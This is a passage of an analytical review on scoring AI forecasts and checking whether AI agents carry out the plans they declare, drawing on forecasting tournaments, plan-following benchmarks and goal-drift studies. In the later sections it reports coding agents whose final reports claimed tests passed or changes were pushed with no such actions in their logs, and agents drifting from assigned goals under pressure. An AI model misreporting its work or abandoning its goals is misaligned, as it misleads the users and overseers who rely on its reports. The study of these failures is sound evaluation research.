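Having a separate model make the forecast removes the working agent's incentive to make it come true, provided the agent doesn't see the forecast or share in its score. The forecast seems to lose little by not drawing on the agent's self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in situations such as a user disputing a correct answer. When the models could consult a record of their past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. A separate model with the same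 record reached 0.28. Both correlations are weak, and the tests measured conduct, not success at long jobs. In the same paper, training models on their own records improved self-prediction in narrow cases but also changed the behaviour being predicted.

A developer can get part of the benefit of separation within a single model. Training on the Brier score alone can destroy accuracy. Damani and colleagues avoided this by taking a model already trained for accuracy and applying the reward only to the text in which it discussed and declared its confidence, and accuracy stayed at 62%. But separation doesn't make a forecaster well informed. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the copies that judged other copies' chances weren't trained on the results and were still badly overconfident.

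Conditional forecasts work best when software enforces the condition. "A 70% chance if I try hard" is useless, since nobody can observe how hard the agent tried. "A 70% chance using method A, with a two-hour limit" is better, because software can enforce both. The agent could still waste the two hours, so the reward for success must also be large enough to make an honest attempt worthwhile.

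## What forecasting tournaments hold their entrants to

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about events that entrants can't influence, such as elections and fuel prices, so entrants can't make their forecasts come true. They can still be vague about what they predicted, quietly revise it once the news comes in, or answer only the easy questions. Organisers have spent years closing these loopholes, and their rules are a good example of how to hold someone to what they declared.

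The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests for people and, since 2024, for AI bots. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that gives AI systems 1,000 questions about the future every two weeks.

### A precise question and a fixed entry

An organiser can score a question only if it names an event, a date and a source that will settle it. In the bot tournament described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), one question asked whether OpenAI would file for a US stock market listing before 15 March 2026. Another asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April, which Metaculus settled at $4.103 using official energy statistics. Even professional question writers get this wrong fairly often. Metaculus annulled 30 of the season's 327 questions, including an ambiguous one that it had also given to human experts. Publishers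 also revise their data, and ForecastBench scores against the latest figures, so a score can change after the event.

Organisers also need to know which forecast to score. Metaculus time-stamps every forecast and keeps earlier ones when an entrant submits an update. Bots on Metaculus get an hour and a half to answer each question. ForecastBench gives AI teams 24 hours to answer all 1,000 questions, which is too little time for a person to do the work by hand.

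Metaculus's 2024 bot rules also banned bot makers from previewing a forecast on an open question and then adjusting the bot. Without that ban, a maker could rerun the bot until it gave an answer the maker liked. Metaculus's general rules disqualify anyone who enters a competition more than once, since someone with ten accounts could enter ten different forecasts and later point to the best. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) explains that if a site scores people relative to one another, a forecaster can also look better by creating puppet accounts that forecast badly.

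### Why the date must come first

If an event has a 10% chance of happening each month, its chance of happening within twelve months is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Two forecasters who declare 10% and 72% may therefore hold the same view, one forecasting over a month and the other over a year. A forecaster who calls the event "likely soon" can claim credit if it happens in month eleven, or say that "soon" meant a little longer if it hasn't happened after a year. Unless forecasters state their horizons beforehand, nobody can tell who was right or even whether they disagreed.

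ForecastBench makes the horizon explicit: each question based on a data series requires eight forecasts that differ only in their date, from seven days to ten years ahead. A model that gave the event above a 10% probability at all eight horizons would be ignoring how much time the event had to occur.

A deadline alone isn't quite enough, because many questions close as soon as the event happens. Suppose the same event has a deadline of twelve months, and the organiser averages a forecaster's Brier scores over the months when the question was open. The first month's forecast is the whole score if the event happens that month, but only a twelfth of it if the event never happens. The first forecast therefore counts for more the earlier the event happens, and a forecaster who thinks the event has a 72% chance of happening by the deadline gets the best expected score by declaring about 91% in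 the first month.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a fix, which is to average scores over the whole period up to the scheduled closing date and give a score of zero for any time left after the event. Each day then has the same weight whatever happens, so forecasters do best by declaring what they believe. However, someone who correctly predicted an early event may get a disappointingly small score.

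Sempere and Lawsen prove that Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, used an improper scoring rule in 2021. In some situations, a forecaster with accurate beliefs could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than the one they believed.

### Forecasts that stand until someone changes them

On Metaculus's main site, a forecast keeps earning a score until the forecaster replaces it. For yes-or-no questions, the baseline score is

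100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. The FAQ's example is a question that stays open for five days and resolves as yes:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New forecast | None | 40% | 70% | None | 80% |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 |

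The average is +27. The forecaster gained by moving from 40% to 80%, but the day at 40% still counted. Making no entry on day four had the same effect as declaring 70% again. Under this rule, a forecast applies to each new day until the forecaster replaces it, and forecasters don't have to justify the change.

Alpha Arena could have applied such a rule. If Claude's 0.72 was a forecast of reaching its bitcoin target, repeating it at the last check would have earned 53 points at that moment, while updating to the fair-game 97% would have earned 96.

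Metaculus's bot tournaments provide good evidence of how well AI systems make one-off forecasts but little evidence of how well they revise them. The tournaments count only the forecast in place when a question closes, and the main ones don't require updating, although a smaller one called Market Pulse does (Metaculus, 2026).

Updating also makes forecasts harder to analyse. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the usual split of the Brier score into calibration and discrimination doesn't readily extend to forecasts with different topics, horizons and weights.

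### What a blank answer scores

Forecasters judged on their average Brier score can improve it by skipping hard questions. An honest forecast of 10%, for example, has an expected Brier score of 0.09. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone whose average is already 0.09 should skip every question with a true chance between 10% and 90%, even when they know that chance exactly.

Even when a tournament scores forecasters against the crowd, a perfect answer can lower their average. If the crowd declares 5% and a forecaster knows the event won't happen, answering 0% beats the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Someone who usually beats the crowd by more than that would lower their average by answering.

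Adding up the scores instead of averaging them removes this reason to skip questions but rewards copying other forecasters. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.31. A fourth person who copies their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Both figures are the same if the event doesn't happen. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. One of the two, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster at the time, thought a newcomer who copied the crowd on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. Metaculus now hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

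The two organisations treat blanks differently:

| | Metaculus bot tournament | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that counts | The one in place at the close | The one submitted by the due date |
| Unanswered question | Scores 0, the average of all entrants | Filled in with 50% or the crowd's forecast |
| Ranking | Sum of peer scores | Average Brier score, adjusted for difficulty |

The peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. Ranking bots by the sum of their peer scores rewards them for answering more questions. In spring 2026, two bots had averages good enough for the top five but came 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 scored questions. A bot can still gain by skipping questions on which it would probably score below its rivals. For contests where forecasts stand over time, Metaculus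 used to multiply part of its prize formula by coverage, the share of a question's duration for which the entrant had a forecast. Metaculus no longer needs this adjustment because time without a forecast now scores zero.

ForecastBench requires an answer to every question. If an entrant leaves a question blank, ForecastBench fills in 50% for questions drawn from data series. The other half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and for those it fills in the crowd's forecast on the due date. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that using the crowd's forecast may look too generous, but they didn't want entrants to gain an advantage by copying prices from the market websites.

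Entrants who leave a market question blank are scored as if they had submitted the market price, which is very generous. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price on every market question. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August 2026, 239 did no better. Most entrants would therefore have matched or improved their market scores by leaving those questions blank. They can't exploit this much, because the leaderboard excludes anyone who answers less than 95% of the questions.

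### When only the top score wins

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts when forecasters want the best expected score, but most contests reward the best rank. Suppose ten forecasters report 70% for an event whose chance really is 70%, and the best Brier score wins the only prize, with ties settled by a draw. An eleventh forecaster who also reports 70% has a one-in-eleven chance of winning, about 9%. Reporting 100% instead worsens that forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30 but raises the chance of winning to 70%, because the forecaster wins outright whenever the event happens.

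If every rival reports 70%, a report of 71% wins just as often as a more extreme one. Real contestants don't know their rivals' forecasts, and their rivals may be exaggerating too, so reports can end up much further from the truth. But if all ten rivals report 100%, the newcomer does better with 90%, which wins outright in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen.

In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled a contest between two forecasters who each care about both a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. They found that competing for rank typically leads forecasters to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Even a small bonus can be enough. In the example with eleven forecasters, reporting 100% raises the expected Brier loss by 0.09 and the chance of winning by 61 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the bonus is worth more than about 0.15 Brier points.

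Some forecasters openly play this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to forecast US college basketball games. He modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, then looked for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament, also rewarded rank. It gave its top 2% of forecasters the title "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference. Entrants in an older Metaculus contest were correctly told that reporting their true beliefs would give them the highest expected score. Prizes depended on rank, though, and the forecast with the highest expected score doesn't always have the highest expected payout.

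Adding questions discourages large exaggerations but not small ones. Suppose the contest has fifty independent questions like the one above, each with a 70% chance. An entrant who reports 100% every time now beats ten honest rivals less than 1% of the time. But an entrant who reports 71% every time beats them about 45% of the time, by winning whenever more events happen than expected. A one-point error hardly matters to anyone using the forecasts. It matters more to anyone trying to identify the best forecaster, since the same entrant would win only 9% of the time by reporting honestly.

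Ranking can also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know, because it may help their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen report that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had blank comments. Bots on Metaculus must post their reasoning, but the 2024 rules kept the comments private until the question closed.

### Prizes that keep forecasters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes, it cannot make honesty strictly the best strategy. Forecasters can report infinitely many probabilities, but there are only finitely many possible winners, so some dishonest report will sometimes do just as well as an honest one.

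Their solution is a lottery weighted by accuracy. With n forecasters and one question, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average R of the others),

where R can be 1 minus the Brier score. In the example, the newcomer's chance is 9.1% with an honest report and 8.3% with a report of 100%. Honesty is the best strategy whatever the rivals do, but even a perfect forecaster can't have more than two chances in n.

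A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. It can also produce a full ranking. If the questions are independent and entrants treat them that way, honest reporting is still the best strategy, and the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. But if two models' Brier scores differ by 0.02, the better one wins each lottery only 51% of the time and would need nearly 7,000 questions for a 95% chance of winning overall.

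Metaculus now divides its prize money more simply, in proportion to the square of each entrant's total peer score. It considers this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Squaring rewards some gambling, but luck matters less as a strong forecaster's total grows. A bot that expects to finish near zero has more reason to gamble, because it wins nothing whether its total is zero or negative.

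### How AI systems rank in 2026

By 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as top humans, although simple setups were still well behind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that Cassi AI's system led the AI entrants. That system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

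Those superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for how hard each question was, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays the same. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts. However, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

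Metaculus made a more direct comparison in early 2026, when a team of ten bots and a team of ten "Pros", forecasters whom Metaculus chose for their track records, answered the same 99 questions. The bots scored 1.25 points per question below the Pros. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result could easily be a tie. A year earlier, the bots had trailed by 20 points. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

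Models running on a short standard prompt do much worse. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* lists Claude Opus 5 as the best model, with a score of 15.9, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 15.6. Two unlabelled scores above them, 34.2 and 24.4, appear to be the baselines for the Pros and the site's community. The scale's zero point is GPT-4o, a much older model.

### Leaderboards as contests

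A leaderboard can create the same incentives as a prize, because developers gain publicity from coming first. A developer might submit many versions of a system and advertise the luckiest, or tune one to make bolder forecasts. A large number of entrants also makes a lucky winner more likely. Dominus analysed the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested on enough market questions and, after correcting for the number of tests, found 442 significantly worse than the market price and none significantly better. This comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because it uses the price on the due date, while the prompts showed one from ten days earlier.

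Small differences in rank deserve little weight. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, and none clearly stood out.

Changing the headline score can also affect incentives. In early 2026, ForecastBench began reporting a "Brier Index", defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, because people found raw Brier scores hard to interpret. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then corrected themselves after readers objected. On a single question, the index is equivalent to scoring by absolute error, which rewards claims of certainty. ForecastBench avoids most of the problem by averaging hundreds of Brier scores before applying the formula, which leaves the ranking unchanged. An evaluator who applied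 the formula to each question and then averaged the results would rank models by absolute error.

Winner-take-all selection can also happen inside a company. Suppose a developer tests eleven versions of a model on ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance of a yes, and keeps the top scorer. If ten versions declare 70% and the other always declares 100%, the overconfident version comes first about 15% of the time, compared with 9% if it also declared 70%. This can happen even if no version is trying to win. The developer can guard against it by testing the chosen version again on fresh questions. Metaculus did something similar when it picked its ten-bot team using one set of questions and compared it with the Pros on another.

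## Whether agents carry out the plans they state

An evaluator can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but has to score a plan by comparing it with what the agent went on to do. That isn't possible when a step depends on a condition that is never met. Claude's bitcoin plan, for example, depended on the RSI falling below 40, which never happened, so Claude neither followed that step nor broke it. Such steps should be left out of the count. Most research deals with simpler steps, such as "run the tests", which the evaluator can at least look for in a log.

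### Turning a plan into a score

In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had language models play the strategy game Civilization VI and keep a diary of their plans. In a sample entry from turn 87, the agent plans to finish off a barbarian unit and move a settler east on turn 88, then found a city at a named spot on turn 89.

Suppose the agent does the first two steps on time but founds the city on turn 96, two tiles from the planned site. Its score depends entirely on the counting rule:

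| Counting rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Every step must happen exactly as written, or the plan fails | 0% |
| Each step counts separately and must happen exactly as written | 67% |
| Each step has ten turns, with half credit for partial execution | 83% |
| Any action of the right kind counts | 100% |

The evaluator also has to extract the steps from the agent's prose, usually with another model's help, and decide how to treat actions the plan didn't mention. Most researchers ignore them, which seems right for plans that weren't meant to be complete.

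### Diary plans in Civilization VI

A game of Civilization VI can last more than 300 turns, and the agents in CivBench played it through 76 software tools. All the models received the same playbook, which told them to write down concrete actions for the next five to ten turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the commitments from a selection of diary entries and labelled each one as executed, partly executed or not executed. The score is

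(executed + 0.5 × partly executed) / all commitments.

A score of 50% could mean that an agent finished half its commitments and dropped the rest, or that it half-finished all of them. The analysis covers 142 commitments from 27 diary entries in 13 games.

| Model | Commitments | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
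| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| All three | 142 | 40.8% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

(The paper gives only the total number of commitments. The counts for each model are the ones that fit its percentages.)

Lateness explains only a little of the shortfall. After ten turns the pooled score was 42.3 points short of perfect, and it rose by only 5.7 points over the next ten. After 20 turns, the agents had not carried out 27.5% of their commitments and had only partly carried out another 18.3%.

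The labels look fairly reliable. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 commitments and agreed with Haiku on 92% of them, for a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The sample is a bigger problem. Andrews and colleagues did not choose the diary entries at random, and they lost seven entries, six of them from GPT-5.4, because Haiku's output was unusable. Gemini's score is based on 19 commitments. The confidence intervals overlap, so Gemini's 66% against Claude's 48% is no reason to trust Gemini's plans more.

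Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish neglect from sensible replanning. One agent planned to found a second city and didn't, but a rival might have taken the site. It is harder to excuse an agent that planned to check its rivals' progress towards victory and didn't, because the check takes a single tool call. The playbook recommended this check every 20 turns, but agents made it only once every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 games they lost, they didn't make it at all in the last 20 turns, when it would have revealed the threat. At least some of the dropped commitments were therefore probably neglect, although the schedule of regular checks came from the playbook, not from the agents' own plans.

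### Every step, in order

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They had three models write a plan for each task, then gave the plan back to the same model. The model worked one action at a time and was free to ignore the plan. The tasks came from four benchmarks and included using websites, fixing software bugs and doing household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation. A run passed only if the log contained every checkable step in the declared order, though the agent could do other things in between.

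Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of runs passed on three of the benchmarks, and 42% to 68% passed on the fourth, WebArena.

These agents may have followed their plans more closely than CivBench's did, even though their figures look worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 45% of the time on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, with plans that averaged 4.8 steps. If each step has the same independent chance of success, a chance of 85% per step would give this result. In CivBench, the average diary entry contained about five commitments, and agents fully carried out 54% of commitments within 20 turns. On the same assumption, they would complete a whole entry about 4% of the time.

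Longer plans failed more often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept to 73% of its shortest plans but 10% of those with eight to ten steps. If it had an 85% chance of following each step, it would keep to about 22% of nine-step plans, so it was probably also more likely to miss each step in a long plan, perhaps because tasks that call for long plans are harder.

It is also unclear how well anyone can judge whether a run followed its plan. Two people who labelled 100 ALFWorld runs agreed with each other only weakly (kappa 0.35), and the scoring software's labels matched theirs about as weakly (0.31 and 0.34). The average pass rates may still be informative, but I would not rely on the verdict for any single run.

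Oota and colleagues also tried enforcing the plan. The model declared one of four planning methods, such as breaking the task into subgoals, and software then ran the task using that method. With DeepSeek, this raised the success rate from 48% to 72% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 42% on the software bugs, but left it about the same on WebArena. The paper's headline gain on ALFWorld, from 48% to 92%, comes from using one method on every task, whatever the model declared. That method tries several plans and keeps the best attempt.

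One of the four methods let the model revise its remaining steps after each action. With this method, all three models completed 100% of their ALFWorld plans but solved only 55% to 66% of the tasks. An agent that can keep rewriting its plan can easily complete it, so an evaluator has to specify which version of the plan to score. One solution, described in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), is to have a model judge how well an agent followed its original plan and, separately, each replacement.

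### Plans that someone else wrote

The largest study of plan-following, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), examined plans that models were given rather than plans they wrote. It analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan, included in the models' instructions, had four phases: navigate the code to find the problem, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

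Their score combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

coverage = plan phases that appear in the run / phases in the plan

order = most phases whose first appearances follow the planned order / phases in the plan

fidelity = phases in the plan / distinct phases in the plan or the run

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three.

In one run, the agent started writing tests at step 1, first opened the relevant files at step 5, edited the code at step 8 and tested its patch at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. Listed in the plan's order, the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence among these numbers has three members, such as 1, 8 and 10, so the order score is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and the overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or 0.91.

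Another agent went straight from navigating to patching and then submitted its work. Its coverage is 2/4, and its order score is also 2/4 because the missing phases can't be in order. Its fidelity is 1, so its overall score is 0.63. The formula penalizes a skipped phase twice, in coverage and in order. But it gives full credit for a phase as soon as it appears, even if the agent only writes one useless test.

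Sorting actions into a few broad phases makes the labels reliable. Two researchers and the software labelled the same 320 actions almost identically (kappa 0.99).

A model can score high without following the plan. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still went through most of its phases, presumably because they had learned this way of working in training. Changing the plan shows whether a model is following it or working from habit. One version told the models to patch the code before reproducing the bug. In the runs where Devstral fixed the bug, its order score was 0.75, the score an agent gets if it includes all four phases and always keeps to the old order.

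The eight settings were the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase removed, two with a phase added, one with the phases reordered, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. Their main effects on the number of bugs fixed were:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No plan | All four models fixed fewer bugs. The loss was small for Devstral and GPT-5 mini and large for DeepSeek-R1. |
| A phase removed | Often worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini lost a lot without validation, but DeepSeek-V3 lost little. |
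| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 did worse. Devstral and GPT-5 mini, which already ran these tests unprompted, changed little. |
| Patching moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 fixes to 196, which is within the noise. Devstral and GPT-5 mini did somewhat worse. |
| Reminder every five steps | All four models fixed more bugs. |

DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least, but its performance dropped the most without it, so a plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely. Its results with altered plans are harder to interpret. The model wrote malformed tool commands in 349 of the 497 tasks when the plan left out reproduction and in 413 when the plan added a closing summary, and those failures may have little to do with the plan's quality.

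Devstral and DeepSeek-R1 were more likely to fix a bug when they followed the plan more closely. The link was also positive for DeepSeek-V3 and slightly negative for GPT-5 mini, but neither result was significant. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its compliance was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones. Scoring it on compliance would therefore have rewarded it for working on harder bugs.

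The most practical finding is that the reminders improved success for every model. Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. But the reminders clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so they may work partly by keeping the agent on the task in general. Forgetting is still a plausible cause of dropped steps. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents remember to do something at a set time in a simulated week while busy with other things, and reports that even recent models have trouble watching for the right moment.

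### Plan, log and final report

Benchmarks prescribe when and how an agent plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) instead examines 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It compares the agents' stated plans, the log of their 355,942 tool calls, and the final messages in which they described their work.

To make the three comparable, they reduced each to a sequence of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing commands. Divergence from the plan is then

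1 − (longest sequence common to the plan and the log) / (steps in the plan).

For example, if an agent plans to read, write and execute, but reads, executes and then writes, the longest common sequence has two steps and the divergence is 1/3. The median divergence was also 1/3 across the 2,646 sessions with both a usable plan and a log. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps.

The 27.7% figure could be too high or too low. A plan to edit one file counts as carried out if the agent edits a different one, which makes the agents look more faithful to their plans than they were. The model that extracted the plans also sometimes invented steps. In a hand check of 171 extracted steps, 33 were not in the agent's text, so some steps counted as abandoned may never have been declared.

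Agents also often had more than one plan. In 535 sessions they kept a formal task list and also described their next steps in prose, and the two overlapped very little (an F1 score of 0.275, where 1 is a perfect match). The lists tended to restate the user's request at the start, while the prose covered the next few steps once the agent had read the code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled the two, but an evaluator who used only one could get a quite different rate of follow-through.

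Sessions with more divergence were no more likely to end with the developer changing or removing the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat this as good evidence of no relationship, but it is weak evidence that divergence did no harm, because the interval still allows for odds a third higher and a crude measure of divergence would tend to hide a real effect.

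The agents' final reports mentioned only 9.4% of their actions. Many of these omissions are reasonable, because the median session had 59 actions and readers don't need a summary that lists them all. Some reports also made claims that the logs didn't support, which is more worrying. One agent reported that all tests passed, although its log contained no test run. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no such command.

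Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). The formula produces some of this pattern. When an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. The report can therefore resemble the plan more than the log only if the agent departs from the plan. The finding may be partly real, since reports from the most divergent sessions also tended to match the plan better, which the formula doesn't require.

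An evaluator should check a plan against the log rather than rely on the agent's account. A second model may also be an unreliable judge. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had one decide whether the log supported 99 claims from the reports, it accepted 67%, while a person accepted 36%. They drew no conclusions from that measure.

### A decision stated just before the action

Agents almost always do what they declare when the action immediately follows the declaration. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), models played poker and stated a decision, such as "call" or "raise", on a labelled line just before submitting the move. The move contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

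Wang also tried software that searched the models' free-form reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the decision. This gave misleadingly high mismatch rates of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini, largely because the software often picked up an option that the model had considered and rejected. Any study that extracts plans from prose could have the same problem.

The poker agents had more trouble acting on their reasoning. In a separate test, Wang gave them a rule that compared the estimated chance of winning with the share of the pot that a player must pay to stay in. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was lower than that share, raise if it was higher by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the required share at 0.167, so the rule required a raise. Haiku restated the rule correctly but decided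 to call because its hand seemed marginal.

Haiku misapplied the rule like this in 11.3% of its decisions and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1%. Of the 218 Haiku errors that Wang analysed, 99.5% were in the cautious direction, so they don't look like random arithmetic slips. In a further run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

An evaluator who compared only the stated decision with the move would give Haiku an almost perfect score and miss these errors. But the rule came from the prompt, so Haiku failed to follow an instruction rather than its own plan. The match also has limited relevance to long plans, because nothing happened between the decision and the move that could have distracted the agent or changed its decision.

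### Goals that drift

Over a long run, an agent may lose track of the goal behind its plan. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four 2024 models as managers of a simulated stock portfolio. In the main experiments, the instructions told the agent to minimise carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first for up to 64 rounds and then switch back to the emissions goal. The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent's investments with those it made when emissions were its only goal. For example, an agent that put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the comparison run but only 60% after switching back would have a drift score of 0.2.

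When asked at the end of each run what goal they were generally following, the agents mostly gave answers that matched their behaviour. GPT-4o mini drifted a great deal and named a wrong or mixed goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted and named the right goal in all 240 runs.

Sonnet was the one notable exception. In the hardest version, which added messages pressing the agent to favour profit, it failed to sell many of the high-emission stocks it had bought earlier. It scored 0.72 out of 1 for this kind of drift, but still named the right goal every time. The match also came from comparing models with one another, so it doesn't establish that an agent's answer reveals whether it drifted in a particular run. The question came at the end, when the agent could look back over its own trades, so its answer was closer to a final report than to a plan.

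Asking models beforehand whether they will follow their instructions may reveal much less. Before every run in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models scored at least 4 out of 5 for commitment to their instructions, but they then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the models always sounded committed, their answers couldn't help predict which runs these would be. A question about a specific rule might have worked better, but the researchers didn't try one.

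Arike and colleagues also tested whether drift came only from the length of the record. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of replies. They tentatively conclude that agents tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour they see in their own record. Similarly, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models held to their goal under pressure but often drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted.

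If this is right, a plan may lose influence because the agent has started doing something else, and not just because the plan is far back in the text. A reminder could help in both cases, but it would probably have to come before the new habit was well established.

### How much of the evidence concerns agents' own plans

Much of this evidence is about whether agents follow instructions. In Liu and colleagues' runs, any plan came from the agent software's standard instructions or from the researchers' variations on them, and Arike and colleagues assigned their agents' goals. Failing to follow an instruction and dropping one's own plan may have some of the same causes, such as forgetting, but an agent that ignores an instruction is overriding someone else's decision, while one that drops its own poor plan may be correcting a mistake.

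Only CivBench, the experiments by Oota and colleagues, and the coding sessions test multi-step plans that agents wrote themselves. In the first two, researchers told the agents to plan. The coding sessions come closest to testing plans that agents volunteer, but they also use the crudest measure of whether an agent carried out a step.

Even so, all three studies found that agents often leave parts of their plans undone. A user who approves a ten-step plan can expect the agent to skip or change some of it, though it will almost certainly take the action it has just announced. The studies' counting rules differ too much to give a single figure for how much agents will skip, and none of the studies establishes how often the agent was right to change course.

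In research on instructed plans, reminders every five steps helped Liu and colleagues' agents fix more bugs. An evaluator could similarly test whether agents drop planned steps because they forget them, by showing an agent its own diary commitments every five turns. If follow-through rose sharply and the agents played no worse, forgetting would probably explain many of the dropped steps. If the agents read the reminders and still dropped the same steps, deliberate replanning would become more plausible. Andrews and colleagues propose tracking commitments in a similar way but have not yet tested it.

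## Promises to users and to other agents

An agent playing Civilization VI wrongs nobody when it drops a step it had planned in its diary. But if an assistant tells a user "I'll remind you tomorrow", the user may decide not to set an alarm, and can reasonably complain if no reminder comes.

### The parts of a promise

Researchers who design systems of several interacting agents have had a formal account of promises since the 1990s. They call them commitments. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment by four things: the debtor, the creditor to whom the debtor owes something, the result that the debtor must bring about, and the group whose rules apply to both of them. Singh left time out to keep the definition simple. Later versions added a triggering condition and a deadline, which gives six parts:

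| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Who owes | An AI assistant in a company chat |
| To whom | Alice |
| What | Booking the room Maple for Friday |
| Under which condition | The agenda is final |
| By when | Thursday evening |
| Who may release the assistant | Alice, or someone whom she or the company's rules authorise |

(The example adapts one that Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) use in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, with a deadline added.)

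The condition and the deadline determine whether a promise has failed. In an example from *Tosca* (2017), a merchant promises to ship goods within five time units of payment if the customer pays within ten time units of the quote. If the customer doesn't pay in time, the promise expires and the merchant has done nothing wrong. If the customer pays in time but the merchant ships late or not at all, the merchant has violated the promise.

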